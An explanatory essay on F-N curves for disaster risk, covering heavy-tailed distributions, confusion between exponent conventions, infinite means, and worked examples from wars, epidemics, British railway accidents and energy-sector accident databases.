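# Fitting F-N Curves to Historical Disaster Records and the Problem of Heavy Tails

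## What an F-N curve made from past disasters shows

An F-N curve is a graph of how often events kill large numbers of people. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the number of events per year that kill N people or more. Both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor, so one graph can show both a train crash that kills five people and an earthquake that kills half a million. Engineers and regulators use F-N curves to assess the risks of dams, railways, chemical plants and reactors. Researchers plot wars and epidemics the same way, though they often call the graph something else.

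People mostly want F-N curves for the deadliest disasters, which are at the far right of the curve and have the fewest entries in any record. How much they can learn from a curve depends on how steeply it falls.

### From a list to a curve

Suppose an invented record lists ten disasters in 50 years. To turn it into a curve, we sort the disasters by number of deaths, count for each one how many of the ten killed at least as many people, and divide each count by 50.

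| Deaths (N) | Disasters at least this large | F per year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 years |
| 90,000 | 2 | 0.04 | 25 years |
| 30,000 | 3 | 0.06 | 17 years |
| 12,000 | 4 | 0.08 | 12.5 years |
| 7,000 | 5 | 0.10 | 10 years |
| 4,000 | 6 | 0.12 | 8 years |
| 3,000 | 7 | 0.14 | 7 years |
| 2,000 | 8 | 0.16 | 6 years |
| 1,500 | 9 | 0.18 | 5.6 years |
| 1,200 | 10 | 0.20 | 5 years |

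Each disaster's count is its rank by number of deaths, which is why Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives "rank/frequency plot" as another name for this kind of graph. He prefers it to a histogram because it avoids sorting the events into bins, which discards information.

F is a frequency, not a probability. If disasters arrive independently at 0.2 a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 18%, not 20%. For rare events the difference hardly matters (0.02 a year gives a 1.98% chance), and many textbooks ignore it.

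On ordinary axes, the area under the curve equals the average number of deaths per year, here 750,700 deaths over 50 years, or about 15,000 a year. The largest disaster, which killed 600,000 people, accounts for 80% of that. Logarithmic axes make this hard to see because that disaster appears as a single point at the bottom right, like any other.

The frequency shown by that dot may be unreliable. It is "once in 50 years" only because the record is 50 years long. If the record covered 200 years and included nothing else as large, the same disaster would appear at once in 200 years. There are no dots past 600,000 because nothing larger happened in those 50 years, but a larger disaster may still be possible.

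### Records, models and limits

The curve above summarises disasters that have already happened, though the ones in this example are invented. Curves of this kind have also been drawn from real accidents. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, compares fatal railway accidents with fatal road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001.

Many published F-N curves are made from possible accidents, not recorded disasters. An engineer lists the accidents that could happen at a plant, works out a probability and a death toll for each, and adds up the probabilities in the same way. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives an example with two possible accidents, one that kills 10 people with a probability of 0.01 a year and one that kills 100 with a probability of 0.001. The curve is therefore at 0.011 for 10 or more deaths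 and at 0.001 for 100 or more, and the expected toll is 0.2 deaths a year.

The most famous calculation of this kind is the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen and his team combined the failure probabilities of a reactor's many components, because operating experience was far too short to supply a record of large accidents. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, writes that earlier estimates had disagreed badly and that one adviser wondered whether anyone should attempt the study before knowing how to do it. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives some reason for that worry by comparing the calculated nuclear curve with a database of 99 real incidents, measured in dollars of damage. Events costing more than a billion dollars were about a hundred times more frequent in the record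 than in the calculation.

A regulator's limit line goes on the same axes, but it is a rule, not a description of the past or of a model. A plant passes if its calculated curve stays below the line. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (Griesmeyer and Okrent, 1981) reviews several proposals. One is by G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, who thought that the expected early deaths from all of Britain's reactors together should be roughly comparable with those from meteorites.

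The F-N format goes back to the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer, who in 1967 proposed a limit line for reactors on a graph of an accident's probability against the amount of radioactive iodine it released. Wellock writes that Farmer bent the line to require large accidents to be especially rare, because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

### How many disasters, and how large

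An F-N curve mixes two quantities that are better kept apart:

F(N) = (events per year) × (share of events that kill at least N)

The invented record has 0.2 disasters a year, and three in ten kill at least 30,000 people, so F(30,000) is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 a year. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) splits the risk of power cuts in the same way. The frequency of large-cost events is the yearly number of events multiplied by the share that pass the paper's cost threshold, which is one in a hundred.

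The two can change independently. If safety measures prevent half of all accidents regardless of size, the curve drops by a factor of two and keeps its slope. If they mainly stop small accidents from growing, the curve gets steeper. Evans, in *Estimating transport fatality risk from past accident data*, therefore estimates the number of fatal accidents and the mean deaths per accident separately. Accident rates on British railways and roads had fallen substantially over the long term. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, likewise fits the sizes of 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 separately from their frequency. A new war began every 1.91 years on average.

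### Power laws, lognormals and heavy tails

On logarithmic axes, the simplest shape for the size part is a straight line. A straight line there means a power law: multiplying the size by a fixed factor always divides the frequency by the same factor. Written out, the share of events that kill at least N is

(N / N₀)^−α

where N₀ is the threshold, the smallest size from which the law holds, and −α is the slope of the line. With α = 2, events ten times as large are a hundred times rarer. With α = 1 they are ten times rarer, and with α = 0.5 only about three times. (The value 1 is the dividing line, since below it the largest events carry most of the expected deaths.) The threshold is not a technicality. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, point out that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and that more often only the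 tail does.

The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Its F-N curve keeps getting steeper, and its mean is always finite. But the bend can be too gentle to detect in the data. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected the death tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BC and concluded that the tail is a power law. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a lognormal to the same epidemics, and it ran very close to the power law.

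With Corral's parameters, the slope of the lognormal curve is about −0.16 at 10,000 deaths, −0.41 at a million and −0.72 at 100 million. It doesn't reach −1 until roughly five billion deaths. So the mean is finite, as it is for any lognormal, but the curve only becomes this steep at a size close to the number of people alive.

Both distributions have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. (Some authors reserve the term "fat tail" for power laws and their close relatives.) If the invented disasters instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average of 75,070 deaths, the chance of exceeding a given death toll would fall by a factor of 2.7 for each extra 75,070 deaths. A disaster that killed at least 600,000 people would then occur about once in 15,000 years, whereas the invented record has one in 50 years.

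### Three conventions for one slope

As above, α is the exponent of the F-N curve. Many papers instead report the density exponent, α + 1, which belongs to the curve for events of exactly size N. Newman derives this relation by integrating a density proportional to N^−(α+1) from N upward, which gives a function proportional to N^−α. The range of sizes from N to 2N widens in proportion to N, so the number of events in it falls more slowly than the density does, by one power of N.

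Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, uses a third number, the tail index ξ. It equals 1/α, so a larger ξ means a flatter curve.

Only the formula shows which convention a paper follows, because papers use the same symbol for different quantities. Clauset and colleagues write α for the density exponent, while Corral writes α for the F-N exponent. Cirillo and Taleb mention that some of the literature restates the tail index ξ as α = 1/ξ, so "tail index" can mean either ξ or 1/ξ.

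| Source and events | Published figure | Convention | To get α | F-N slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset: wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths | 1.53 | density exponent | subtract 1 | −0.53 |
| Cirillo and Taleb: epidemics above about 200,000 deaths | 1.62 | tail index ξ | divide 1 by it | about −0.62 |
| Corral: the same list, above about 33,000 deaths | 0.344 | α itself | nothing | about −0.34 |

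The margins of error also need converting. Clauset's ±0.07 stays the same, because subtracting 1 only shifts the range. The standard error of 0.52 on Cirillo and Taleb's ξ of 1.62 becomes an asymmetric range for α, from 0.47 to 0.91. Anyone who mistakes this ξ for a density exponent will get the right slope by coincidence, because 1.62 is almost exactly the golden ratio, for which subtracting 1 and taking the reciprocal give the same result. With a ξ of 3, the same mistake would give an α of 2 instead of 0.33.

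The conventions also explain why published exponents for wars seem to conflict. *War Size Distribution* (González-Val, 2014) reports exponents that are always below 1, while Clauset reports 1.53. The results agree because González-Val's Pareto exponent is α and Clauset's is α + 1, which makes Clauset's α 0.53.

Even Farmer's original line, which had a slope of −1.5, had this problem. Almost twenty years later, Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) clarified that the line is a density, not a cumulative curve. If the density is per unit of iodine released, a slope of −1.5 corresponds to a slope of only −0.5 on a cumulative curve.

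Mixing up the conventions can change an answer completely. A commenter on an online forum estimated how many deaths to expect from releasing a new AI model if there were a 1-in-10,000 chance that it would kill all 8 billion people. Multiplying the two gives 800,000. Smaller catastrophes would add to that, so the commenter assumed a power law with an exponent of 1.60, described as typical of war deaths. If 1.60 is α, the curve starts at 25.3 million deaths and its mean is α/(α − 1) times that, or about 67 million.

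But 1.60 looks like a density exponent. It matches the average in *How bad could a war get*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that collects published war exponents from 1.35 to 1.74. The post defines its exponent through the probability of an event of a given size and says that values below 2 imply an infinite mean, which is true of density exponents but not of α. The underlying research fits this reading, since *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) puts the exponent for whole wars at 1.5 to 1.7 across several studies, including Clauset's. The α for wars is therefore about 0.60, and the formula α/(α − 1) does not apply because the mean is infinite when α is below 1.

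No catastrophe can kill infinitely many people. If the curve stops at 8 billion deaths and still has a 1-in-10,000 chance at that point, an α of 0.60 gives a starting point of about 1,700 deaths and an expected toll of about 2 million. The error made the answer more than 30 times too large.

Mistaking the published exponent for α can just as easily make large disasters look too rare, if the calculation extrapolates from common events to larger ones, as most do. Clauset's data contain 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths in 181 years. With α = 0.53, a war as deadly as the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, should happen about once in 220 years. Clauset's own simulations gave once in 161 years. Using the published 1.53 as α would give once in half a million years.

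## Why a slope of -1 decides where the expected deaths lie

The slope of an F-N curve determines whether large disasters or small ones cause more of the deaths. If disasters ten times as large are five times rarer, they kill twice as many people in the long run as the smaller ones. If they are twenty times rarer, they kill half as many. The death tolls are equal when a tenfold rise in size brings a tenfold fall in frequency, which is a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes.

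The expected number of deaths per year is the average over a very long run of years. In *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, Spouge and Skjong (2015) list "potential loss of life" and "expectation value" among its other names, and call it a useful simple measure of the risk to a whole group of people.

### Adding up the deaths

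A straight F-N curve has the formula

F(N) = C · N^−α

where C sets the height of the line. To find how many deaths come from events between two sizes a and b, cut the range into narrow slices. The number of events per year in a slice is the amount by which F falls across it, which for a slice of width dN is αC · N^−(α+1) · dN. Each of those events kills about N people, so the slice contributes αC · N^−α · dN deaths a year. Adding up the slices from a to b gives

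Cα/(1−α) · (b^(1−α) − a^(1−α))

When α is exactly 1 this would divide zero by zero, and the sum is C · ln(b/a) instead.

If b is ten times a, the bracket becomes a^(1−α) · (10^(1−α) − 1), so the expected deaths in each tenfold range are 10^(1−α) times those in the range below. With α = 0.5, each range contributes about three times as many deaths as the one below it. With α = 1.5, it contributes about a third as many, and with α = 1, every range contributes the same number.

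In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) describes the α = 1 case using earthquake energy. He says earthquakes with energies between E and 2E release as much energy in total as those between E/2 and E, because there are twice as many in the lower range but each releases half as much.

(The formula does not give the area under the stretch of curve between a and b. An event that kills a million people raises F at every N up to a million, so its deaths are spread along the whole axis. Only the area under the entire curve equals the expected deaths. With α = 0.5, the area under one stretch is twice the deaths from events of those sizes.)

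The table below applies the formula to events that kill between 1,000 people and 8 billion, a range of nearly seven tenfold steps.

| α | Deaths in each tenfold step, relative to the step below | Share from events of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths | Share from events of 800 million to 8 billion deaths | Mean deaths per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 0.08% | 68.4% | 2.8 million |
| 0.8 | 1.58 | 2.5% | 38.5% | 92,000 |
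| 1.0 | 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 15,900 |
| 1.2 | 0.63 | 38.5% | 2.5% | 5,750 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 68.4% | 0.08% | 3,000 |

The shares for α = 0.5 and α = 1.5 are the same in reverse order, as are those for 0.8 and 1.2. This is because the share at each end depends only on how far α is from 1 and whether it is above or below 1. With α = 0.5, about one event in 1,300 falls in the top step, and those events account for 68% of the expected deaths.

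The distribution of expected deaths changes gradually as the slope passes through −1. With α = 0.8, the top step has less than half of the deaths, and the top two steps together, which cover events that kill more than 80 million people, have 63%. The tail still dominates, since only about one event in 8,600 is that large. Over seven steps, a curve with α = 0.98 hardly differs from one with α = 1.02, and they would differ sharply only if the line went on forever.

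Hanson argues that if the slope is flatter than −1, people who are willing to spend money on preventing small wars or earthquakes should be willing to spend far more on preventing the largest, because the greater damage more than makes up for the lower frequency. He says this depends on the power law continuing to very large sizes, and treats it as a reference case.

There is some reason to doubt that the power law holds at the largest sizes. Hanson's later Overcoming Bias post, *Rah Power Laws*, quotes a reply from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who had helped test a collection of claimed power laws. Shalizi says that in ten of twelve cases the power law holds only with an exponential cut-off, a factor that makes the curve fall steeply at large sizes. Hanson accepted that this reduces the worst fears.

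If the curve bends, the rule applies to each part of it separately. Each successive step contributes more expected deaths than the last, at least until the slope reaches −1. If that happens at a low enough death toll, most of the expected deaths come from moderate disasters. Corral's lognormal for epidemics reaches −1 at too high a death toll to make much difference.

### What an infinite mean is

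If the line has no end and α = 1, each further tenfold step adds the same number of expected deaths, so the total is infinite. The total is also infinite when α is below 1, because each step adds more than the last. It is finite only when α is above 1, because the contributions then shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

No single disaster has to be infinite for this to happen. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out how easily such distributions arise. Pick a number at random between 0 and 1 and divide 1 by it. The result is always finite, but its mean is infinite. (The chance that it exceeds 100 is 1 in 100, and the chance that it exceeds 1,000 is 1 in 1,000, so this is a power law with α = 1.)

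In the St. Petersburg lottery, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives 2 dollars if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three and so on. Each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected payoff. The expected payoff is therefore infinite, though few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play.

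A real casino has limited money. If it can pay at most 2^33 dollars, about 8.6 billion, and pays all of it when a game runs longer, the expected payoff is 34 dollars. Doubling the casino's funds adds one dollar to the expected payoff. So at α = 1 a cap turns an infinite mean into a modest one, and the exact cap matters little.

The cap matters more on flatter curves. With α = 0.5, the expected deaths grow with the square root of the cap, so doubling the cap adds about 41%. Lowering it from 8 billion to 800 million removes the top step of the table, which holds 68% of the total. With α = 1.5, the same change removes less than 0.1%. The cap makes the mean finite in every case, but on a flat curve the mean depends largely on the cap chosen.

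The expected deaths also depend on how we treat events that the line would place above the cap. The table leaves them out. Hanson's simplest model counts them as disasters that kill everyone, which would double the expected deaths when α = 0.5. The earlier calculation for an AI model treated the cap the same way, and 800,000 of its 2 million expected deaths came from events counted at the cap.

Chen and Wang defend the use of models with an infinite mean, even though the number of people and the amount of money are finite. They argue that these models often fit the data better, and that putting bounds on them can give varying or even misleading results. They also cite estimates of α below 1 from many fields besides disasters. In one analysis of banks' operational losses, which include fraud and failed systems, six of eight business lines had an α below 1, though only two were significantly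 below it.

I would put the case for these models in terms of how much data it takes to notice the cap.

With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 1,000 deaths, only about one event in 2,800 on the uncapped line exceeds 8 billion deaths. With α = 0.8, only about one in 330,000 does. A record of a hundred disasters therefore looks nearly the same with or without a cap, even though the cap largely determines the mean.

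### Averages that grow with the record

When α is below 1, the average toll of past disasters, the obvious estimate of the mean toll, tends to rise as the record gets longer.

In a record of n events, the largest is typically near the size that one event in n exceeds, which is the threshold multiplied by n^(1/α). Matsui, Mikosch and Wintenberger (2023), in *Self-normalized partial sums of heavy-tailed time series*, show that when α is below 1, the sum of all the events grows at the same rate as the largest one. Their result doesn't require the events to be independent. It allows large events to come in clusters, provided that the clusters don't last forever. Dividing the sum by n gives the growth of the average:

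sample mean ∝ n^(1/α − 1)

With α = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so doubling the number of events roughly doubles the average. With α = 0.8 the exponent is 0.25, and it takes sixteen times as many events to double the average. At α = 1 the average grows only logarithmically.

Newman explains the same effect through the largest value observed. In any finite record, that value limits the average. A longer record will probably contain a larger maximum, which raises the average again.

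If there is a real cap, the growth must eventually stop, but this can take a very long time. In the first row of the table, the true mean is 2.8 million deaths per event, but the median record of ten events averages about 35,000, and the median record of 100 events averages about 320,000. About five in six records of 100 events underestimate the true mean. The rest contain an exceptionally large disaster and often overestimate the mean by a lot.

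The average would rise even if nothing about the process had changed, so a rising average does not by itself mean that disasters are getting worse. A low average is also weak evidence that the risk is low.

### The largest event's share of the total

Because the sum and the largest event grow at the same rate, the largest event never becomes negligible when α is below 1. The exact result comes from a 1981 paper by Bingham and Teugels, which Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples with Regularly Varying Tail*, restates for use in wireless networks. (There the largest term is the signal that a phone wants and the others are interference.) As the record grows, the average ratio of the sum to the largest event approaches

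1/(1 − α)

The ratio is 2 for α = 0.5 and 5 for α = 0.8. As α approaches 0, the ratio approaches 1, so a single event accounts for almost all the deaths.

On average, the largest event causes a larger share of the deaths than 1 − α, the reciprocal of the average ratio, because the average of a varying positive quantity's reciprocal is greater than the reciprocal of its average. Nguyen also derives a formula for the distribution of the ratio, and integrating it gives an average share of about 63% for α = 0.5 and 34% for α = 0.8.

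Individual records vary widely around these averages. When α = 0.5, the largest event causes more than 80% of all deaths in about a third of long records, so the invented record of ten disasters, in which one event caused 80% of the deaths, would not be unusual.

Nguyen also cites O'Brien's theorem that the largest event's share of the total shrinks to zero if and only if the mean is finite. A capped curve has a finite mean, so the share eventually shrinks. But it starts shrinking only once the record contains several events near the cap, which takes many thousands of disasters when α = 0.5.

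### Slopes slightly steeper than -1

A curve with α = 1.2 has a finite mean even without a cap, but the average of past events converges to it slowly.

For ordinary quantities such as people's heights, the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as much data. That rule holds only if the variance is finite, which for an uncapped power law requires α above 2. For α between 1 and 2, under the scaling that Matsui and colleagues use, the error shrinks as n^(1/α − 1), the same expression as before but with a negative exponent. Halving the error then takes 8 times as many events at α = 1.5, 64 times at α = 1.2, and 2,048 times at α = 1.1.

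A cap makes the variance finite, so the ordinary rule eventually applies again. But with α = 1.2 and the table's threshold and cap, only about one event in 190 million on the uncapped line exceeds the cap, so no disaster record will ever be long enough for this to help.

The average of a historical record is usually too low, even when the slope is somewhat steeper than −1, because the record usually lacks the very large events that account for much of the expected deaths. With α = 1.2, the median largest event in a record of 100 events is about 63,000 deaths, yet larger events account for about 41% of the expected deaths. Even with 1,000 events, about 27% of the expected deaths come from events larger than the median maximum.

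Newman illustrates how unequal these distributions are with American wealth, for which α is about 1.1. At that value, the richest 20% of people would own about 86% of the total. When α is below 1 and there is no cap, the share of the top 20%, or even of the top 1%, approaches 100% as the sample grows.

An estimate of α close to 1 is therefore a reason to distrust the average, whether the estimate is above or below 1. When analysts cannot exclude an infinite mean, Chen and Wang recommend considering methods based on the ranking of the observations instead of on averages. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, goes further and argues that most standard statistics rest on theorems designed for thin tails, and that people must adapt or abandon those statistics. Abandoning the mean seems too strong for capped death tolls, since their mean exists and decisions often depend on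 it. But analysts have to estimate it from a model of the tail and an explicit cap rather than from the average of the record.

### Aversion to large accidents

So far, every death has counted equally, so a thousand deaths in one explosion weigh the same as a thousand in separate car crashes. The largest events dominate on a flat curve only because more people die in them.

Many safety rules also include a preference about risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter of the engineering textbook, describes limit lines of the form C/n^α, where α is the regulator's choice and not a measure of how often accidents happen. It calls a limit line with a slope of −1 risk neutral and one with a slope of −2 risk averse. The Dutch limit for industrial plants has a slope of −2. It allows accidents with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years at any one plant, and accidents with 100 or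 more deaths at most once in 10 million years.

The calculation can also include an aversion to large accidents directly, by counting a disaster that kills N people as N² instead of N. Each tenfold step then contributes 10^(2−α) times as much as the step below it, and the dividing slope moves from −1 to −2. The largest events would dominate the total for every α in the table, including 1.5, where they cause less than 0.1% of the expected deaths.

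## Building the curve from accident records: transport, energy and nuclear plants

An F-N curve depends on how its list of accidents was compiled. The compiler decides what counts as one accident, how many people must die for it to be included, which deaths count, and which years to cover. The analyst must also choose whether to divide the accident counts by years or by a measure of activity, such as kilometres travelled or electricity generated. These choices come before any fitting and can change the slope of the curve as well as its height.

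### One railway, several curves

British trains are a convenient example because the record is short. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, lists every fatal train collision, derailment and overrun on the national network from 1967 to 2019. There were 81, and they killed 321 people. He treats collisions between trains and road vehicles separately. There were 196 of those, mostly at level crossings, with 273 deaths. Combining the two lists changes the curve considerably:

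| Deaths (N) | Train accidents | F per year | Train accidents and collisions with road vehicles | F per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1.53 | 277 | 5.23 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.83 | 82 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.34 | 23 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.094 | 7 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.057 | 3 | 0.057 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.019 | 1 | 0.019 |

The combined curve starts more than three times as high but ends at the same point, because no collision with a road vehicle killed more than 11 people. Between one death and ten, the slope steepens from about −1.2 to about −1.6. Both curves are valid, but combining the lists makes sense for measuring how dangerous the railway is to everybody, and probably not for deciding whether to buy better signalling.

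A few accidents could go on either list. At Great Heck in 2001, a car came off a motorway and onto the track. A passenger train hit it and then collided with a freight train, and ten people died. Evans counts this as a collision with a road vehicle, while the railway industry counts accidents of this kind as derailments in its risk model. Moving it to the list of train accidents would raise the number with ten or more deaths from five to six, an increase of 20%, but the total by only about 1%. Doubtful cases matter most at the right-hand end of the curve, where each accident is a large part of the count.

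The main difficulty at the left-hand end of the curve is the large number of people who die one at a time. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, reports that about 260 trespassers and suicides died on Britain's railways each year in the 1990s. Officials classed 49% of them as trespassers, because they recorded a suicide only if a coroner had found one. In the 2000s the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, applied broader criteria for suicide. The total hardly changed, but the trespassers' share fell to about 18%. On a curve that included trespassers, it would look as if the railway had prevented most trespasser deaths.

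Records can also be incomplete, even in a country with a long tradition of railway inspection. The list contains no collisions with road vehicles away from level crossings before 1976, but they appear fairly regularly from then on. Evans suspects earlier officials may have recorded the victims as trespassers.

The minimum death toll for inclusion has a simpler effect. If the list of train accidents had included only those with at least five deaths, the curve would start at 0.34 accidents a year instead of 1.53, and the points further right would not change. But the average toll would rise from 4 deaths to 12. Two databases with different minimums therefore have different average tolls even if they are drawn from the same accidents.

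Injuries raise a similar problem. British railway companies often count "fatalities and weighted injuries", where a major injury counts as a tenth of a death and a minor one as a two-hundredth. For train accidents, Evans estimates that this makes the toll about 1.53 times the number of deaths. A curve plotted using this combined toll therefore lies further to the right, and would seem to exceed a limit line meant for deaths alone.

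The choice of years matters because large accidents are so rare. *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (Evans, 2000) covered 1967 to 1997. After Evans had finished the paper, but before it was due to appear, two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in the worst accident for more than a decade. His later list gives 31 deaths for it. Accidents with at least 30 deaths had occurred on average once in 16 years up to the end of 1997, once in 11 years up to the end of 1999, and once in 18 years up to the end of 2019. The starting year matters just as much. The deadliest accident on the list, at Hither Green in November 1967, killed 49 people, so a record that began two months later would have a maximum of 35 deaths.

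### When the accident rate falls

The 81 accidents in 53 years average 1.53 a year, but that average is a poor description of almost every year in the period. There were 25 fatal train accidents between 1967 and 1971, ten between 1987 and 1991, one between 2007 and 2011, and none between 2012 and 2019. Over the 53 years, the distance trains covered annually rose from about 0.45 billion kilometres to 0.6 billion.

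Evans handles both changes with one formula:

expected accidents in year t = A × (train-kilometres in year t) × e^(−bt)

where A sets the general level and b is the rate at which accidents per kilometre decline. He assumes that accidents occur independently around this expected number and finds the A and b that fit best. The decline is 7.4% a year, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. By 2019 the expected number was 0.289 accidents per billion train-kilometres, and multiplying by that year's 0.603 billion gives 0.17 accidents a year.

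The curve for all 53 years is therefore about nine times too high for 2019. On that curve, an accident with at least ten deaths occurs once every 11 years. If we keep its shape but lower it to the 2019 rate, such an accident occurs once every 93 years.

When risk is falling, averaging over all years overstates the current risk, and the problem gets worse as the record gets longer. The curves published by HSE covered 1967 to 2001, and for those years Evans's later list contains 79 train accidents with 313 deaths, or 8.9 deaths a year. Evans estimated the risk at the end of 2001 at 4.3 deaths a year, roughly half that average. By 2019 the average over all years had fallen to 6.1, but his estimate of the current risk had fallen to 0.69. The extra 18 years improved the estimate of the curve's shape by adding information about accident sizes, but they made its height more misleading.

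It therefore makes sense to use data from all years to estimate the curve's shape and the trend to set its height, provided the shape has not changed over time. Evans plotted the deaths in each accident against time and found a slight upward slope that was not significantly different from zero, so he treats the average as constant at 3.96 deaths per accident.

That decision is reasonable, though it doesn't prove much. The 60 accidents up to the end of 1986 killed an average of 3.4 people each, and the 21 since then killed 5.6. Most of the difference comes from two accidents, at Clapham Junction in 1988 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Without those two, the later average is 2.7, and without Hither Green the earlier one is 2.6. With so few accidents, we could miss a large change in either direction.

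The estimated rate is also uncertain, as later accidents show. Evans's formula implies about three fatal train accidents between 2008 and 2019. None happened, and the formula gives that outcome a probability of about 5%. Then, according to RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25*, there were two in five years, at Carmont in 2020 and Talerddig in 2024. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025*, from the government's accident investigators, describes the second as a head-on collision on a single-track line, which killed one passenger. If the rate had stayed at 0.17 a year, the probability of two or more accidents in five years would have been about one in five. The two accidents are therefore weak evidence that the railway had become more dangerous, and the earlier years without any are weak evidence that the risk had disappeared.

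Other countries' railways have improved at similar rates. According to a summary of Evans's work by PACTS, a British transport safety organisation, Europe's accident rate fell by 5.6% a year from 1990 to 2019, leaving it 78% lower. Deaths still vary a lot from year to year. Six accidents killed 51 people in 2016, and two killed nine in 2019, when the estimated average was 16.4 deaths.

In his 2003 paper, Evans prefers to estimate the current risk of train accidents from a trend, because there are so few accidents that he needs every year of data. For roads he prefers recent data alone, since there are plenty of accidents and the estimate then doesn't depend on choosing the right trend.

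### Comparing the record with the industry's model

The railway industry also estimates the same risk with RSSB's Safety Risk Model, which combines the causes and consequences of about 130 kinds of accident, using data on near-accidents and expert judgment. For train collisions, derailments and overruns, its estimates of deaths have always been higher than those from Evans's method. It estimated 11.3 deaths a year in 2001, compared with his 4.3, and 2.3 in 2016, compared with his 0.9.

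Evans concluded in 2003 that his own estimate was preferable. One reason for caution is that a historical average tends to be too low when the slope is close to −1, while a model can include accidents larger than any on record. But the model could also overestimate the risk, and a few more decades without a very large accident wouldn't show which estimate is better.

A model is more useful for working out what a new safety system would do, although the accident list can answer some of that too. One purpose of the HSE curves was to separate the accidents that Automatic Train Protection could have prevented. This system brakes a train if the driver passes a red signal or goes too fast. Evans's later list classes 32 of the 81 train accidents as preventable in this way, including ten of the 18 with at least five deaths but only one of the five with at least ten. If the system had been in place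 from 1967 and had worked every time, the curve would have been 40% lower at one death and 20% lower at ten. It would have become a little flatter, even though the railway was safer at every size. (The 20% is a single accident, Ladbroke Grove.)

### Energy accidents and the unit of activity

Accident records need a measure of traffic to compare railways over time, and a measure of energy to compare coal with gas or oil. The choice of energy measure can affect the comparison between fuels more than the accidents themselves do.

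The largest collection of severe energy accidents is the Energy-related Severe Accident Database (ENSAD), which the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland set up in the 1990s. An accident counts as severe if it meets any of seven criteria, which include at least five deaths, at least ten injuries, at least 200 people evacuated and at least $5 million in damage. For F-N curves, researchers generally use the accidents with at least five deaths, because records of deaths are more complete than those of injuries or evacuations.

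ENSAD covers the whole supply chain of each fuel, from extraction to final use. An explosion in a coal mine therefore counts as a coal accident, even though no power station was involved. The deadliest oil accident in the data for 1970 to 2008 was a collision in the Philippines in 1987 between a tanker and the passenger ferry *Doña Paz*, which killed 4,386 people. The researchers group countries by whether they belong to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, and this collision accounts for almost a quarter of all the oil deaths recorded outside it. The curve for oil would be very different if the collision were classed as a shipping accident.

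In *Comparative Assessment of Severe Accidents Risk in the Energy Sector*, Spada, Burgherr and Hirschberg compare fuels by dividing the number of accidents by the energy produced. They measure energy in gigawatt-years. One gigawatt-year is the electricity that a one-gigawatt power station generates in a year of continuous operation. They convert the heat in coal, oil and gas to electricity by assuming an efficiency of 35%.

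For coal, their totals give the following results:

| Coal accidents with at least 5 deaths | Per year | Per gigawatt-year | Deaths per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 1970–2008 | 2.2 | 0.005 | 26 |
| Outside the OECD, without China, 1970–2008 | 4.2 | 0.016 | 36 |
| China, 1994–1999 | 136 | 0.43 | 14 |
| China, 2000–2008 | 135 | 0.16 | 13 |

The number of severe accidents per year in Chinese coal mining hardly changed between the two periods, so an F-N curve per year would show no improvement. Accidents per gigawatt-year, however, fell by 62%. Spada and colleagues suggest that one cause of this fall was the government's closure of small private mines in favour of large ones.

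The Chinese figures start in 1994 because severe under-reporting makes earlier years unusable. If a random half of the accidents were missing, a curve drawn from those years would be too low by a factor of two but would have the right slope. More likely, officials left out small accidents more often than large ones, which would also make the curve too flat. Combining the early and late years would create an apparent surge in accidents in the 1990s that was really due to better reporting.

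A change in the denominator can be just as misleading. *Comparative Accident Risk Assessment of Energy System Technologies for the Energy Transition* (Spada and Burgherr, 2023) extends the OECD data to 2020. The number of severe coal accidents rises from 87 to 113, which continues the earlier rate of about 2.2 a year, but the energy produced rises from 18,792 to 65,621 gigawatt-years. Annual output in the 12 added years would have had to be about eight times as high as before to account for that increase. The accident rate per gigawatt-year falls by more than 60% between the two papers, and most of this must come from a different way of counting energy rather than from safer mines.

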